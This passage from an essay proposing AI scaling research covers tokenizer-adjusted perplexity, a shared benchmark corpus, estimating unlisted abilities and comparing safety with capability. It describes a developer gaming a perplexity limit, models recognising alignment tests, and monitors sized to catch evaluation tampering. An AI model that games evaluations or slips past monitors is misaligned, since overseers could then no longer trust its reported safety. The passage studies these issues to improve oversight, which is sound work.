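where n_A and n_B are the numbers of tokens into which the two tokenizers divide the text. Before the adjustment, Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity of 4.10 and seemed better than Gemma 3 27B, at 4.74. But Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than the reference and Gemma's only 2.1% more. After the adjustment, Mixtral scored 4.99 and Gemma 4.90, so their order reversed. Bits per byte makes the same correction.

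Choosing the text is harder. A public collection like WikiText-2 may be in a model's training data, which would lower the loss without making the model more capable in general. A company's private code avoids that problem but favours models trained on similar code. OpenAI notes that its code dataset would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Microsoft's Suleyman, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the industry will need other datasets.

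An independent body could collect fresh text in perhaps eight areas, including code, biology and several languages, and let developers run their base models on it under supervision. Replacing half the text every six months would keep it out of training data, and the remaining half would link old results to new ones. The computation would cost very little, since a trillion-parameter model can process 100 million tokens in about 140 processor-hours. It may be harder to find text written without AI, which matters because a model might predict AI-assisted text unusually well.

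To test the measure, researchers could relate bits per byte in each area to the abilities of one developer's base models, then use that relationship to predict the abilities of another developer's base models. If the prediction errors were no larger than those within a single developer, the measure would be comparable enough to set a common limit. If they were larger, the figures would be useful mainly for tracking each developer's own trend.

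Developers might also manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, a developer could train its model to give every such token a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. This would add 0.1 to the average loss, enough to move a model from 0.70 to an apparently safe 0.80. An auditor who looked at the loss on individual tokens would easily catch this, but would find it harder to catch a developer that trained less on one kind of text in the test. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development.

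### Finding abilities that nobody listed

Researchers cannot count what they have not found, but they can estimate it with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams would separately search a new model for abilities that its predecessor lacked. If they found a and b abilities, with m on both lists, the estimated total would be

total ≈ a·b/m

If one team found 40 abilities, the other found 30 and 12 were the same, the estimated total would be 100. Together the teams would have found 58, leaving about 42 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every ability is equally easy to find. Both teams will probably miss the obscure ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

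The organisers could check this by secretly fine-tuning some unusual abilities into a copy of the model and counting how many the teams found. The teams might use AI agents to try many tasks, or look for passages on which the new model's loss had fallen sharply. Two teams of five people working for three months might cost about $1 million. The search would be reliable enough if the teams found nearly all the planted abilities and if, over the following year, users reported few abilities missing from both lists, none of them dangerous. The planted abilities have to be realistic, since fine-tuning may create abilities that are easier to trigger than those a model learns in pretraining.

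### How safety properties change with scale

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. A developer could report better safety scores just by training a more capable model. Some of that improvement may be real, because a model that knows more can also avoid more false statements. But the higher scores are not evidence that the developer's safety work had any effect, and the improvement may not extend to properties such as honesty about the model's own mistakes.

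According to IT之家, recent results from Anthropic show the automated misalignment score falling as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being evaluated complicates this result. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Larger models might therefore be safer, or they might only be better at recognising safety tests.

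Researchers could separate safety from capability by comparing models that are equally capable for different reasons. They could take a larger model with little reinforcement learning and a smaller one with more, match them on general ability, and give both the same safety training. They would then measure how often each model resists jailbreaks, admits errors and cheats when a grader is faulty, using both obvious and realistic tests. If the matched models always got the same score on a safety test, that test would probably be measuring general ability. A consistent difference across several seeds would be evidence that the test measures something else, which researchers could then track across model sizes. Reusing models from the earlier studies would keep the cost to perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Matching the models would be difficult because two models with the same average ability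 can have quite different strengths.

Researchers also need to measure scaling curves for oversight. OpenAI expects the main current methods of alignment auditing to degrade further as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Kaplan acknowledges that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but thinks that enlarging monitor models in proportion could help to catch misconduct such as tampering with an evaluation. Researchers could test this by having monitors of five sizes watch models of five sizes, and finding the smallest monitor that catches 95% of the planted misconduct for each model size. If a monitor a tenth of the model's size is always enough, oversight will stay affordable. If larger models need monitors that are a larger fraction of their size, the results would show developers roughly when oversight will become too expensive.

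### Objections to doing this research

Research on scaling can also speed up AI development. Any developer could use the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to get a better model from the same computation, and Patel and Han's results might encourage companies to put more effort into data. The danger is greatest in the study of reinforcement learning, because an accurate curve would help a company decide where to spend its money. Large developers probably have better curves already, so publication would mostly help smaller developers. Researchers could reduce the harm by publishing how accurate the forecasts were and withholding the training recipe, though this would make the work harder to check. The search for unlisted abilities and the safety comparisons do much less to speed up development.

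Disclosure can also help competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, for example by training on another model's outputs, stealing secrets or reading blog posts about promising techniques. Most of the proposals here would reveal much less than these methods do. A loss figure indicates how good a base model is, but not how to build one. OpenAI accepted that its figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and decided that shared safety measures were more important.

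Disclosure also carries legal risks. Mowshowitz expected that securities law might keep Anthropic from releasing its loss figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market flotation was due to end, but Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. An independent evaluator could examine more sensitive data and publish only the conclusions, but outsiders may then lack evidence they need. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's study of the company, and outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Sealed forecasts avoid much of this problem because they become public only when the model does.

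Results also date quickly. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals in early 2025 gave the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models scored under 2% when it was released, and by the time of the request OpenAI had reported 25% for o3. A study that takes a year will describe models well behind the frontier, and a new kind of training could make its fitted curves useless. This is a strong reason not to spend much on measuring the thresholds of particular abilities. It matters less for testing forecasting methods, because a method's errors over a 16-fold increase in computation remain informative after the models are obsolete. Researchers can also run new tests on an open series of models years later.

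The money might do more good elsewhere, such as in better tests of dangerous abilities. An earlier Open Philanthropy programme funded several benchmarks that developers or governments have since used to test frontier models before release, which is a more direct benefit than a better theory of emergence would bring. Forecasts are worth paying for only if someone would act on them, by delaying a training run or preparing safeguards earlier. That is a good reason to start with the shared text and the public record of forecasts, which cost little and can influence decisions within a year or two.

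A small charity would find the open series harder to justify than the companies would. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far less. The whole series would use about 1% of 10²⁶ operations. If developers want outsiders to accept forecasts as a reason to continue training, they could reasonably pay for testing whether such forecasts work.
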